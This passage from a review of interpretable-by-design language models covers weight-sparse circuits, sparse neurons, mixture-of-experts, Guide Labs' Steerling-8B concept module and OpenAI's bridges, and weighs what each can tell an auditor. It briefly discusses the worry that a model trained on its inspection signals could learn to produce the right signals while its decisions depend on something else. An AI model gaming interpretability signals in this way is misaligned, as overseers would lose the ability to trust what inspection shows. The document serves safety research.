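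Even the GPT-3 goal is distant. It is difficult to keep models readable with this method beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, although the two counts are not strictly comparable. The same limit appears in the abstract for ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, and in a review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked below the summary how the method would scale, since the circuitry behind a model's high-level goals presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

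### The dispute over faithfulness

A small circuit is useful to an auditor only if the full model uses it. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on models trained on simple stories and found reasons to doubt that the full models use the circuits found in them. The main result still mostly held up. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three language tasks, but on the third only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. Drori's training code also ran about three times as fast as OpenAI's, so some of the compute OpenAI reported was unnecessary.

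The doubts come from four tests of the pruned circuits:

- **A nonsense task.** The normal task was to continue a sentence with "he" or "she" to match a name. Drori changed the correct answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the nonsense answer more than 95 percent of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task.
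- **Missing attention.** In the full model, one head attended strongly to the name. In the pruned circuit it attended equally to every token, and the circuit succeeded only because its remaining value channels happened to be silent everywhere except on names.
- **Changed roles.** One node was negative on female names in the pruned circuit but positive on male names in the full model. Another detected questions only after pruning.
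- **Wrong generalisation.** In sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the model should continue with "him". Drori pruned on examples in which the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. The full model was right 81 percent of the time when both had the same gender, so it must have been matching the first name. Many of the pruned circuits gave the right answer almost no probability in those cases.

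The last test is the most worrying for audits because someone who relied on one of those circuits would have predicted the opposite of what the model does on a whole class of inputs.

A researcher who works on a related method suggested an explanation in the comments. Suppose five nodes push an answer by +5, −4, +3, −3 and −1, which cancel out. If pruning keeps only the first and third, the circuit pushes the answer by +8, an effect the full model never had. With thousands of nodes to choose from, the search can produce almost any behaviour this way. The commenter recommended removing random or adversarially chosen sets of nodes instead, so that a circuit cannot depend on one convenient combination.

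The criticism doesn't apply equally to OpenAI's circuits. Drori set the removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, but later thought that mean ablation might have been more faithful, even though it takes about 100 nodes to match a pronoun. Gao and colleagues used mean ablation and tested whether each circuit was necessary. But they acknowledged that their circuits fail a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which checks whether the model works equally well when nodes that supposedly don't matter are given values from unrelated inputs. Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed, which leaves open whether weight-sparse training is promising.

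Independent evidence also suggests that a circuit extracted from a sparse model can be unnecessary for its task. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a weight-sparse model the size of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, and extracted circuits for four tasks. On two of them, removing the circuit barely changed performance or even improved it. But only about 68 percent of this model's weights were zero, so the result is weak evidence about models in which 99.9 percent are.

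Yan and colleagues tested an alternative to sparse training that rewrites each weight matrix of an existing dense model as the product of two sparse ones. After some further training, the rewritten GPT-2 Small predicted text as well as the model trained to be sparse (a loss of 3.44 against 3.45) with the same number of nonzero weights, and its circuits passed the necessity test on all four tasks. The rewriting and further training took 20.6 million tokens, against 2.9 billion for sparse training. This comparison leaves out GPT-2's original training, which a developer with a dense model has already done. Training the model to be sparse had no visible advantage, at least at this moderate level of sparsity.

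### Reading one weight at a time

Even with better pruning, each circuit would still describe only one task, and the same weight may do something else on other text. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) examines whether people can understand single weights across the whole training distribution. Its method removes one weight from an otherwise intact model, which avoids the problem of nodes that cancel out.

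For each weight, they recorded where in a body of text its removal changed the model's predictions most. A language model looked at these places and wrote up to 100 candidate rules, each a short Python function that picks out the tokens where the weight should matter. One weight in OpenAI's sparse model, for example, matters at the words "import" and "from". To score a rule, the researchers restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it did not:

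recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored where the rule applies − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

The second quantity, inverse, is the share of the added loss that goes away when the weight is restored only where the rule doesn't apply. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to at most half of all tokens. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 10 units. If restoring the weight where the rule applies leaves the loss 1 unit above normal, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else instead leaves the loss 8 units above normal, inverse is 0.2. The score is then 0.8, which is high enough to pass.

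The researchers applied this to samples of nonzero weights from four models:

| Model | Pass on the text used to write the rule | Pass on new text | Pass reliably across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's weight-sparse model (Python) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's weight-sparse model (stories) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model (stories) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

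The abstract of *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (ICML 2026) reports the more favorable figures from the middle column, 17 to 35 percent for sparse models and 5 to 9 percent for dense ones. The strictest test lowers all the figures but widens the relative gap. About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights pass that test.

The result supports the claim that weight-sparse training changes the model itself and doesn't merely make it easier for a pruning algorithm to find small circuits. It is still far from what an auditor needs, since 85 percent of the nonzero weights in the best model have no reliable rule, and a rule specifies only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Most rules refer to one token or its immediate neighbours, and they cannot easily express ideas such as whether a phrase refers to a person. The language in which the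 rules are written is therefore part of the reason that only 15 percent of the weights have reliable rules, and a richer language might explain more. Changing the language model that writes the rules shifts the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points but doesn't change the order of the four models.

The comparison with dense models is somewhat unfair, because few researchers expect single weights to be the right unit for interpreting a dense model. Neurons may be a better unit. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a language model matched verbs to their subjects. When a model had to work out which state a city is in and then name that state's capital, small groups of neurons represented the intermediate steps, and changing them changed the answer. Nobody had trained these models to be interpretable. The advantage of a sparse design is how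 much more researchers can read in it than in a dense model, and they are learning to read more of dense models.

### Making neurons sparse instead of weights

A cheaper approach leaves the weights dense and reduces how many neurons are active at once. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic tried a mild version in 2022, a new activation function called the softmax linear unit. It multiplies each neuron's input by that input's share of the total after exponentiation:

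output of neuron i = xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + …)

If four neurons have inputs of 4, 0, 0 and 0, their outputs are 3.8, 0, 0 and 0. If all four inputs are 1, each output is 0.25. A signal therefore passes almost unchanged when it is concentrated in one neuron but shrinks when it is spread over many. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that more neurons each responded to a single concept and that the models predicted text as well as before.

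The function makes small activations smaller without removing them, so the gain in readability has a possible drawback that wasn't apparent at first. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) points out that the function can hide a neuron's additional meanings instead of eliminating them, as its inventors had acknowledged. The paper's own design imposes a hard limit, so that in each MLP layer of the main model only the 8 most active of 8,192 neurons pass anything on.

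The researchers tested whether the neurons were readable by having a language model describe each one from the texts that activated it most, then use the description to guess which of 20 new texts would activate it. Random guessing would score 0.5. The sparse model's neurons scored 0.866, against 0.605 for a dense model that predicted text equally well. Width alone does not explain the difference, because a dense model with the same 8,192 neurons per layer scored only 0.667. In 14 of 15 further examples, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to reproduce the model's prediction almost fully, and the median was 12.

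The cost of this is much lower than the cost of sparse weights. The equally good dense model had 1,024 neurons per layer, so readability took eight times as many. The chip must still compute the input to all 8,192 neurons to find the top 8, but it could skip the outputs of the rest. On that basis, the MLP layers need about four times as many multiplications as in the dense model, and the attention layers need no more than before. Across 35 models of different widths and sparsity levels, Korznikov and colleagues fitted the relationship

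loss ≈ 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the width of the MLP layers relative to the residual stream and K is the number of active neurons. Cutting K from 64 to 8 then requires layers about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss constant.

In a further experiment, Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the wider, sparse layers. The two layers computed nearly the same thing, but only the sparse one was readable. Each dense neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse ones, and one dense neuron mixed body parts with expressions of time.

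All of these models are tiny, with five layers, and were trained only on short children's stories. Korznikov and colleagues note that models of this size cannot represent abstract reasoning or much knowledge of the world. Nobody has measured whether the fourfold penalty grows or shrinks in large models.

### Sparsity that developers choose for efficiency

Developers already use designs with routers and experts, called mixture-of-experts models, for efficiency. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) tests whether these models are also easier to interpret. It finds that experts mix unrelated concepts less than dense MLP layers do, and that hundreds of experts can be labelled automatically without training any extra model. Researchers had disagreed about whether experts specialise in broad subjects or in particular words. The experts in this study mostly performed narrow tasks, such as specific linguistic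 operations.

The developer gives up nothing to get that readability, but it is coarse. An expert can contain a very large number of weights, and knowing what its task is reveals little about how it carries out the task. Korznikov and colleagues describe the active units in these models as still polysemantic, but an expert can have a clear role even if each of its units does several jobs.

In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) changed the mixture-of-experts design to make the model easier to interpret. Their model, MoE-X, also makes neurons sparse within each expert, and its router favours the experts with the sparsest activations. They report performance comparable to that of dense models on chess and language, with much better interpretability. For a frontier developer, however, the relevant commercial comparison is with a mixture-of-experts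 model optimised for efficiency, since the developer would be giving up that model rather than a dense one.

The strongest commercial case for sparse neurons comes from work that had nothing to do with reading them. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, from the AI company Sakana AI and the chip maker Nvidia, added a small penalty on activations during training and wrote GPU code that skips inactive neurons:

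| Weights in the model | Accuracy, ordinary model | Accuracy, sparse model | Speed in use | Speed in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.4% | 40.4% | +17.0% | −1.5% |
| 1 billion | 44.6% | 44.7% | +18.1% | +7.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 46.4% | 46.2% | +18.8% | +11.6% |
| 2 billion | 49.1% | 48.8% | +20.5% | +21.9% |

The gains grew with model size, while the average number of active neurons per layer fell from 39 in the smallest model to 24 in the largest. Adopting such a design would reduce the compute a developer needs.

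Cetin and colleagues measured speed, energy and accuracy, but did not set out to test whether each neuron has a single meaning. The average of 24 active neurons gives some reason for optimism, because it is not far from the 8 that made Korznikov and colleagues' small models readable. But the number varies widely between tokens. Predictable fragments, such as parts of web addresses, activate few neurons, while informative words, such as "formaldehyde", activate many more, and some tokens activate several hundred. The models may therefore be least sparse on the text that an auditor most needs explained.

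A model can become more efficient without becoming easier to interpret. Developers often prune a finished model to save memory, which leaves it with sparse weights. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) examined vision transformers, which process images, after this kind of pruning. It found that their circuits were larger than those of the original dense models, however heavily the search for circuits penalised size. These results may differ from OpenAI's because of how the models were trained. A model that is sparse for most of its training can arrange its computation around the few connections it has, but pruning a finished model removes connections that its computation already depends on.

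GPUs handle whole experts and inactive neurons well but scattered individual weights badly, so commercial pressure also favours the first two. Gao and colleagues found that sparse weights, unlike sparse neurons alone, let more neurons be active at once without mixing their meanings. They are interested in combining sparse weights with experts, partly to make better use of the hardware. Sparse weights currently have the best evidence of readable circuits, but developers have the least reason to adopt them. The kind of sparsity whose benefits already outweigh its drawbacks at 2 billion weights still needs the test that Korznikov and colleagues ran on their five-layer models.

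## Experiments that build models around named concepts

Sparse designs make a model's parts easier to read, but someone still has to work out what each part means. Designers can instead choose the meanings in advance and train the model to express its answers in terms of them. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs did this with Steerling-8B, and they report that the interpretability tax is small and does not grow with scale. Their claim is the strongest published challenge to the belief that a readable model must cost far more than an opaque one. Guide Labs sells the technology, so the claim is worth checking against the details of its experiments.

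The idea began with the concept bottleneck models that Koh and colleagues introduced for classification in 2020. A model that identifies birds, for example, might first predict the colour of the wings and the shape of the beak. Ismail and colleagues extended the idea to generative models in 2024 and added an unlabelled side channel. Sun and colleagues built concept bottleneck language models for narrow tasks in 2025, using a few concepts, such as "sport" and "business" for sorting news. Steerling-8B is much larger than these earlier models and has far more concepts.

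### Splitting the hidden state

For each position in a text, a transformer's last layer produces a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises what the model has computed there. Steerling-8B's hidden state has 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model multiplies this list by a list of weights for each token in its vocabulary, which gives every token a score, and the tokens with the highest scores are the likeliest to appear. Guide Labs placed a concept module between the hidden state and this output layer. It works as follows:

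1. A small network estimates how strongly each of 33,732 labelled, or "known", concepts is present, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Each known concept has its own learned list of 4,096 numbers. The module multiplies each list by the concept's strength and adds up the results.
3. A second network does the same for 101,196 "unknown" concepts, which have no labels and which the model finds for itself during training.
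4. The module subtracts both sums from the hidden state. What remains is called the residual (which is unrelated to the residual stream).
5. The output layer receives the known part, the unknown part and the residual added together.

The output layer only multiplies and adds, so each token's score is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions. In an invented example, if the hidden state is (3, 2) and the output weights for the token "olive" are (2, 1), an ordinary model would compute a score of 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8.

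| Part | Strength × concept's numbers | Share of the hidden state | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known concept "Mediterranean cuisine" | 0.9 × (2, 0) | (1.8, 0) | 3.6 |
| An unknown concept | 0.5 × (1, 2) | (0.5, 1) | 2.0 |
| Residual | – | (0.7, 1) | 2.4 |
| Total | | (3, 2) | 8.0 |

The sum would be exact even if the concepts were meaningless, because the residual makes up any difference. The decomposition is useful only if the concepts account for most of the score and their labels are accurate.

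Guide Labs therefore added three terms to the usual training objective. The first rewards the model for detecting the right known concepts. The labels apply to whole passages, so the model combines its estimates for each token into the probability that the concept appears at least once in the passage. If the estimates for three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the combined probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.78. The second term trains the unknown concepts to reproduce whatever the known ones leave out, and the third penalises overlap between the known and unknown parts. Guide Labs also drops the residual at random during training, so that the model cannot rely on it too heavily.

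Another problem is leakage, where a concept carries information beyond its label. A concept labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender if that helps the model predict the next word. To limit this, training began by feeding the output layer the correct labels instead of the model's own estimates, then phased out the labels. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute to each prediction.

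The module still has superposition. About 135,000 concepts share 4,096 numbers, so their directions must overlap, as the three arrows did in the two-neuron example. But here an auditor knows how many directions there are, where they point and what a quarter of them are supposed to mean. Someone still has to work out what the unknown concepts stand for, as with the features of a sparse autoencoder.

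Steerling-8B also differs from most language models in being a diffusion model. It starts from a block of 64 blanks and fills them in, beginning with the ones it can predict with the most confidence. Because it was trained on text with blanks, researchers can estimate how much a word in the prompt mattered by comparing it with a blank. Most deployed language models predict one token after another and were not trained on blanks, so a developer that wanted these estimates would have to change more than the last layer. The concept module itself works with both kinds of model.

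### A library of 33,732 concepts

The module needs text with concept labels, and Guide Labs found no existing library that was broad enough. It built its own, called Atlas, in three stages:

1. An open model with 24 billion parameters, Mistral Small 3.1, tagged 44 million short passages from 6.6 million documents. This produced about 14 million different tags.
2. An algorithm sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" ended up together. The researchers discarded about 17,000 incoherent clusters, had Mistral name the others and merged near-duplicates.
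3. A much smaller model learned to assign the resulting labels and applied them to about 11 billion passages, or 1.5 trillion tokens.

Labelling adds little to the compute needed for training. The smaller model has 0.6 billion parameters and uses about two operations per parameter to read a token, so labelling the corpus took roughly 1.8 × 10²¹ operations. That is about 2 percent of the 7.6 × 10²² used to train Steerling-8B. The share would fall for a larger model trained on the same text, because the compute needed for labelling depends only on the amount of text.

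The quality of the labels is mixed. In a test of 100 concepts, people saw only each concept's most characteristic words and judged whether they formed a recognisable idea. The words were judged recognisable in 55 percent of responses, borderline in 27 percent and incoherent in 17 percent. In a second test, on 34 concepts, people rated how well different names fitted the words without knowing where the names came from. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, against 3.50 for names that other people had written and 2.72 or less for names borrowed from similar concepts. The names are therefore good when the words form a recognisable idea. The labels assigned in the third stage are less reliable. When Mistral judged how well they fitted the passages, they averaged 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means the concept is moderately present.

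The choice of concepts limits what an auditor can learn. All but about 126 of the labels describe a text's topic, and 38 percent of the library concerns science. The other 126 or so include roughly 80 labels for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 for matters relevant to alignment. A concept such as "fraud" would presumably be active whenever the model writes about fraud, so its activity would be little evidence of whether the model is trying to defraud anyone.

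### Whether the cost grows with scale

To measure the cost, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models: ordinary and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module. They gave each family four compute budgets and trained four to six model sizes on each budget. For every budget, they fitted a curve to find the model size with the lowest loss (the error in predicting text). They then fitted a power law to the four best losses:

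lowest loss = a × (compute)^α

A more negative α means that loss falls faster as compute grows. A separate fit estimated the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data. The ranges in brackets are 90 percent intervals:

| Family | Loss exponent α | Loss that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Ordinary with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
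| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module imposes a small offset that does not grow with scale. In a shorter summary, they write that models with and without the module have the same slope, with a small constant gap between them.

However, the model with concepts has the steeper fitted slope in both pairs, and the intervals do not overlap. A thousandfold increase in compute would reduce the loss of an ordinary model by 34 percent and that of an ordinary model with concepts by 38 percent. Taken literally, the fits imply that the gap shrinks as compute grows and that models with concepts eventually overtake those without.

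Madsen and colleagues give a more plausible explanation. The library is the same size in every model, so the module adds 74 million parameters even to their smallest network, which has only 9 million. This puts the smallest models at a disadvantage that fades as models grow, which makes the slope look steeper than it is. The fits therefore cannot separate this temporary disadvantage from any lasting one caused by the module. They give no evidence that a lasting disadvantage grows with model size, but they do not establish that it stays constant either.

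The comparison also covers a narrower range than the claimed "three orders of magnitude". The budgets run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50. The smallest and largest budgets were both higher for models with the module, so the two kinds of model overlap over only a tenfold range. The range reaches three orders of magnitude only if it includes Steerling-8B, which has no equivalent opaque model to compare it with.

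Steerling-8B provides a test of the forecasts because it used about 250 times as much compute as the largest budget in the experiment. The simple power law predicted a loss of 2.25, and a formula that allows for loss that more compute can't remove predicted 2.61. The actual loss was 2.72. At the fitted slope of −0.072, even closing the smaller gap, from 2.72 to 2.61, would take (2.72/2.61)^(1/0.072), or about 1.8, times as much compute. With developers' compute growing fivefold a year, this amounts to a delay of about four months. The forecasts are therefore too coarse to show whether the module would delay a developer by a few days or a few months, and that difference matters because the median lead at the frontier lasted seven weeks.

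The argument that the delay would be only a few days depends on the module being small. It accounts for about 4 percent of Steerling-8B's parameters, and a 4 percent increase in compute would delay a developer by about nine days. If the number of concepts stays fixed, the module grows in proportion to the length of the hidden state, while the rest of the network grows with the square of that length and with the number of layers. Madsen and colleagues therefore project that the module would make up less than 1 percent of a frontier model's parameters. But they also hope to reach millions of concepts. Each known concept needs two lists of 4,096 numbers, one to detect it and one to represent it, so a million of them would add about 8 billion parameters and double the size of Steerling-8B. Whether the module's share stays small depends on how many concepts people need to understand a more capable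 model.

### Whether larger models become more readable

Madsen and colleagues also report that readability improved with scale on all four of their measures. Models from larger training runs detected known concepts more accurately, separated the known part from the unknown part more cleanly, passed more of each prediction through the concepts, and had concepts that raised the scores of more fitting words. If this holds at the frontier, the premise that more capable models are harder to make readable would be wrong for this design.

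Two of the measures are weaker than they sound. When Steerling-8B's main training ended, about 88 percent of the contributions to its scores came from the concept module, but this figure includes unknown concepts as well as known ones. In the "olive" example, the same measure would be 70 percent, although the only concept with a label contributes 45 percent. Mistral, the same model that wrote the concepts' names, also rated how well the concepts match them. It gave Steerling-8B an average of 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means that many of a concept's top words are off topic and 4 means that most of them fit.

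The trend was also less steady during the training of Steerling-8B than it was across models. The match between concepts and names peaked in the first third of the run and then slipped. The overlap between the known and unknown parts rose sharply in the final third, fell during a second stage of training and then nearly doubled when Guide Labs trained the model to follow instructions. Madsen and colleagues are unsure why instruction training had such an effect. The effect matters for audits because the public uses models that have had this kind of training, and frontier developers now do much more of it than Guide Labs did.

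### Steerling-8B against other models

The best-known result is the comparison with open models of similar size. The average in the table covers seven benchmarks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects on which guessing scores 25%, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Training compute | MMLU | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1x | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
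| LLaMA2 7B | about 2x | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2x | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2x | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4x | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5x | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16x | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |

Madsen and colleagues describe this as scoring within about 10 percent of the other models on average, with much less compute. That is correct, but the average includes two older models that Steerling-8B beats. Steerling-8B scores 17 percent below the other four models' average of 62.4, and on MMLU it trails each of them by more than 17 points.

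Steerling-8B's lead over the two older models comes entirely from the math benchmark GSM8K. Without it, Steerling-8B averages 52.9, compared with 54.0 for LLaMA2 7B and 54.6 for DeepSeek 7B. Steerling-8B scored only 14 on GSM8K after its first stage of training, and reached 44 after a second stage that included much more mathematical text. The comparison therefore reflects the choice of training data at least as much as the architecture.

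LLaDA 8B is the most informative comparison, because it is also a diffusion model and used only about twice as much compute. It scores 10 points higher on average, which is hard to dismiss. However, Guide Labs made mistakes unrelated to concepts. Its training schedule came to blank out too much of the text, about 80 percent by the end of the first stage. MMLU scores started to fall when the share passed one half, and ended the stage at 30. They recovered to 46 in the second stage, but nobody knows what they would have been with a better schedule.

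Guide Labs did not train the same model on the same data without the module, and only that comparison could show how much of the gap is due to the module. The main run took about three weeks on 320 chips, so a second run would have been a considerable expense for a small company, though a trivial one for a frontier developer.

The gap widened after instruction training. The instruction-trained model averaged 33.6 on six benchmarks, compared with 54.7 for LLaDA 8B and 55.4 for LLaMA3 8B, and it beat only LLaMA2 7B. All of these models are far from the frontier. The largest public estimates of frontier models' training compute are several thousand times higher than Steerling-8B's 7.6 × 10²² FLOP.

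### Choosing between readability and performance

Some of the most useful evidence about the tax comes from small experiments that Guide Labs ran to settle the design. These used a network with 1.5 billion parameters and changed one choice at a time, so they have the matched comparisons that the full-size model lacks:

| Choice | Effect on readability | Effect on cost or capability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
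| Remove the residual | Every prediction passes entirely through concepts | Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, falls from about 36 to 31 percent (guessing scores 25) | Keep the residual |
| Compress the unknown concepts | Their share of predictions, together with the known ones, falls from about 90 to 80 percent | This part of the module becomes about 15 times smaller, with no loss of capability | Compress |
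| Keep feeding in correct labels half the time | Match between concepts and names is 3.7 out of 5 instead of 2.6 | None | Keep feeding them in |

Removing the residual is the closest thing to a test of a fully concept-based model, and it caused a clear penalty that lasted throughout training. Madsen and colleagues kept the residual partly because they did not know how this penalty would change at larger scale. The finding that interpretability carries only a small penalty therefore applies to a model that can also use information outside its named concepts.

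*Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs' announcement of the model, reports a more favourable result, in which removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. Both results can be true, because the finished model was trained without the residual some of the time, whereas the small models in the experiment never had one during training. The residual could also matter a great deal on a few unusual inputs even if its average effect is small, and those inputs are often the ones that concern an auditor.

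In these three cases, Guide Labs chose readability only when that didn't mean giving up performance or savings, even though interpretability is its main selling point. A frontier developer has more to lose from a weaker model, so it would probably make the same choices or be less strict about readability.

### What the concepts leave unexplained

A short forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises a more basic objection. It describes the model as a diffusion model with something like a sparse autoencoder before the output layer, plus training that pushes the autoencoder's features to match labelled concepts. It calls this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the signals that people use to inspect it. A model trained this way may learn to produce the right signals while its decisions depend on something else. The poster was sceptical but asked interpretability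 researchers for their views.

Madsen and colleagues reply to part of this by distinguishing two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is causally faithful if its variables take part in the computation, if it correctly predicts what happens when someone changes them, and if training has prepared the model for such changes. It is semantically faithful if the labels describe the variables accurately and the labelled variables account for enough of the output. The module passes the causal test, which a sparse autoencoder fails. In the example, reducing the strength of "Mediterranean cuisine" from 0.9 to 0.4 lowers the score of "olive" by exactly 2, provided the other parts stay the same. It is therefore wrong to say that the concepts might have no causal effect.

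They also argue that explanations produced after training can be arbitrary. Two training runs may produce models that perform equally well but work differently internally, and autoencoders trained from different starting points find different features. Guide Labs fixes the known concepts before training, so people can examine the model from every run using the same concepts.

However, a model with a fixed vocabulary may not use each word in the same way every time. If "sports" also carries information about gender, a problem called leakage, an explanation that uses the concept can be causally faithful and still misleading. An auditor would correctly predict the effect of turning the concept down but misunderstand why it happened. The extra training terms reduce this risk, but success is also measured using the labels the model was trained on. The forum post's worry therefore applies more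 to the concepts' meaning than to their influence.

Experiments with steering provide some independent evidence. Guide Labs took the list of numbers that represents a concept and added it to the hidden states in earlier layers, to see whether the model would write about that concept. A language model scored the resulting text for how strongly it expressed the concept and for its quality, each from 0 to 2:

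| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after the first stage of training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after training to respond to it | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

At first, steering made the text noticeably worse, and roughly a third of the concepts never became active however strongly the researchers steered, a failure they link to rarer concepts. They explain that the model had never encountered such changes during training. This suggests that the earlier layers did not already use the module's concepts in their own computation. The second stage of training taught the model to respond to steering, which made steering more useful. But it also made steering weaker evidence that the model relies on these concepts, because a model that has learned to respond to a signal may not rely on it the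 rest of the time.

The main limit of this design for an auditor is that it does not explain the earlier layers. Steerling-8B has 32 of them, and they do nearly all of the computation before the module receives the result. If the model answers a legal question, the module may show that "contract law" and a formal tone contributed to the next word, without showing how the model reached its answer or whether it evaluated a different one. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They describe their kind of interpretability as a guarantee about particular questions and do not claim that people can understand the whole model. To find out what happens in the earlier layers, an auditor would still need the same post-hoc methods as for any other model.

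## Experiments with cheaper substitutes

A developer that finds sparse weights and concept modules too expensive could keep its dense model and look for a cheaper way to get some of the same benefit. It could study a more readable stand-in model, lightly modify the finished model, or use interpretability tools to guide the last stages of training. None of these changes the most expensive part of training, so the developer gives up little of its market position. An auditor could learn much more about the model people use from some of these options than from others.

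### Bridges between a dense model and a sparse one

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to use their weight-sparse models in this way. They trained a sparse model alongside a finished dense one and linked the two with translators called bridges. There is a bridge before every attention layer and every MLP layer. Its encoder converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and its decoder converts them back. Both multiply the activations by a matrix, and the encoder then keeps only the largest values.

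A sparse model that merely gave the same answers might reach them by a different route. The training objective therefore adds three requirements to the usual one of predicting text:

1. **Translation.** The encoder must predict the sparse activations from the dense ones, and the decoder must do the reverse.
2. **Dense to sparse.** When a text passes through the first few layers of the dense model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the sparse model, the prediction must match the dense model's own.
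3. **Sparse to dense.** The same must hold when the text starts in the sparse model and finishes in the dense one.

A four-layer model has eight attention and MLP layers in total, so there are 2⁸, or 256, ways to take each layer from one of the two models. Training uses only the runs that switch from one model to the other once.

Researchers can then make a change in the sparse model, where they know what a channel means, and translate it into a change in the dense model. Suppose a channel is +1 inside a double-quoted string and −1 inside a single-quoted one, and the decoder turns one unit of it into (0.3, −0.1) in the dense model. To make a double-quoted string look single-quoted, they would add −2 × (0.3, −0.1), or (−0.6, 0.2), to the dense activations.

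Gao and colleagues ran two such tests on the same four-layer dense model. In the first, they changed a channel that records the type of quotation mark, and the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. In the second, they changed a channel that marks lines beginning with words such as "if" or "while". These lines end in a colon in Python. The dense model became more likely to produce a colon after "return True", but the effect was weaker than in the first test. They interpret this as a partial edit of what the dense model represents.

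These are preliminary results on two simple choices, with channels that the researchers picked by hand. They show that the sparse channels correspond to something that influences the dense model's output, but not that the dense model computes it with the same circuit. Gao and colleagues also found that the two kinds of model mostly do poorly on the same tokens, but this is weak evidence, because models that work differently could do poorly on the same text.

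Bridges also don't avoid the extra compute that sparse weights require, since somebody still has to train and run the sparse model. Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to explain a whole frontier model this way. They propose training a bridged model on a narrow but important set of situations instead, such as ones involving deception, refusal or goal-seeking. They think this could support safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. They haven't tested the idea, and it would require examples covering the ways a model might deceive.

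### Anthropic's replacement models

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a replacement model that keeps more of the original model. It keeps the attention layers but replaces the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that it predicts a layer's output from that layer's input, so it can take the layer's place. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

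The best replacement for the research model chose the same next token as the original in 50 percent of cases. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. This made the test harder than one on ordinary text, which contains many easy tokens, but it left out the original's mistakes. The replacements' MLP outputs had an average error of about 11.5 percent for the research model and 21.7 percent for Haiku.

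Because of these errors, Ameisen and colleagues mostly study a local replacement model, built for one prompt at a time. They fix the attention patterns at their values in the original model and add back the transcoder's errors. The output then matches the original model's exactly, but it would match even if the features explained very little, as with Steerling-8B's three parts.

A better test is to make the same change in both models and compare the effects. One layer after a change, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). The effects differed more in later layers, and the errors in their size were worse with larger transcoders. The method still predicted fairly well which features influence which others, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

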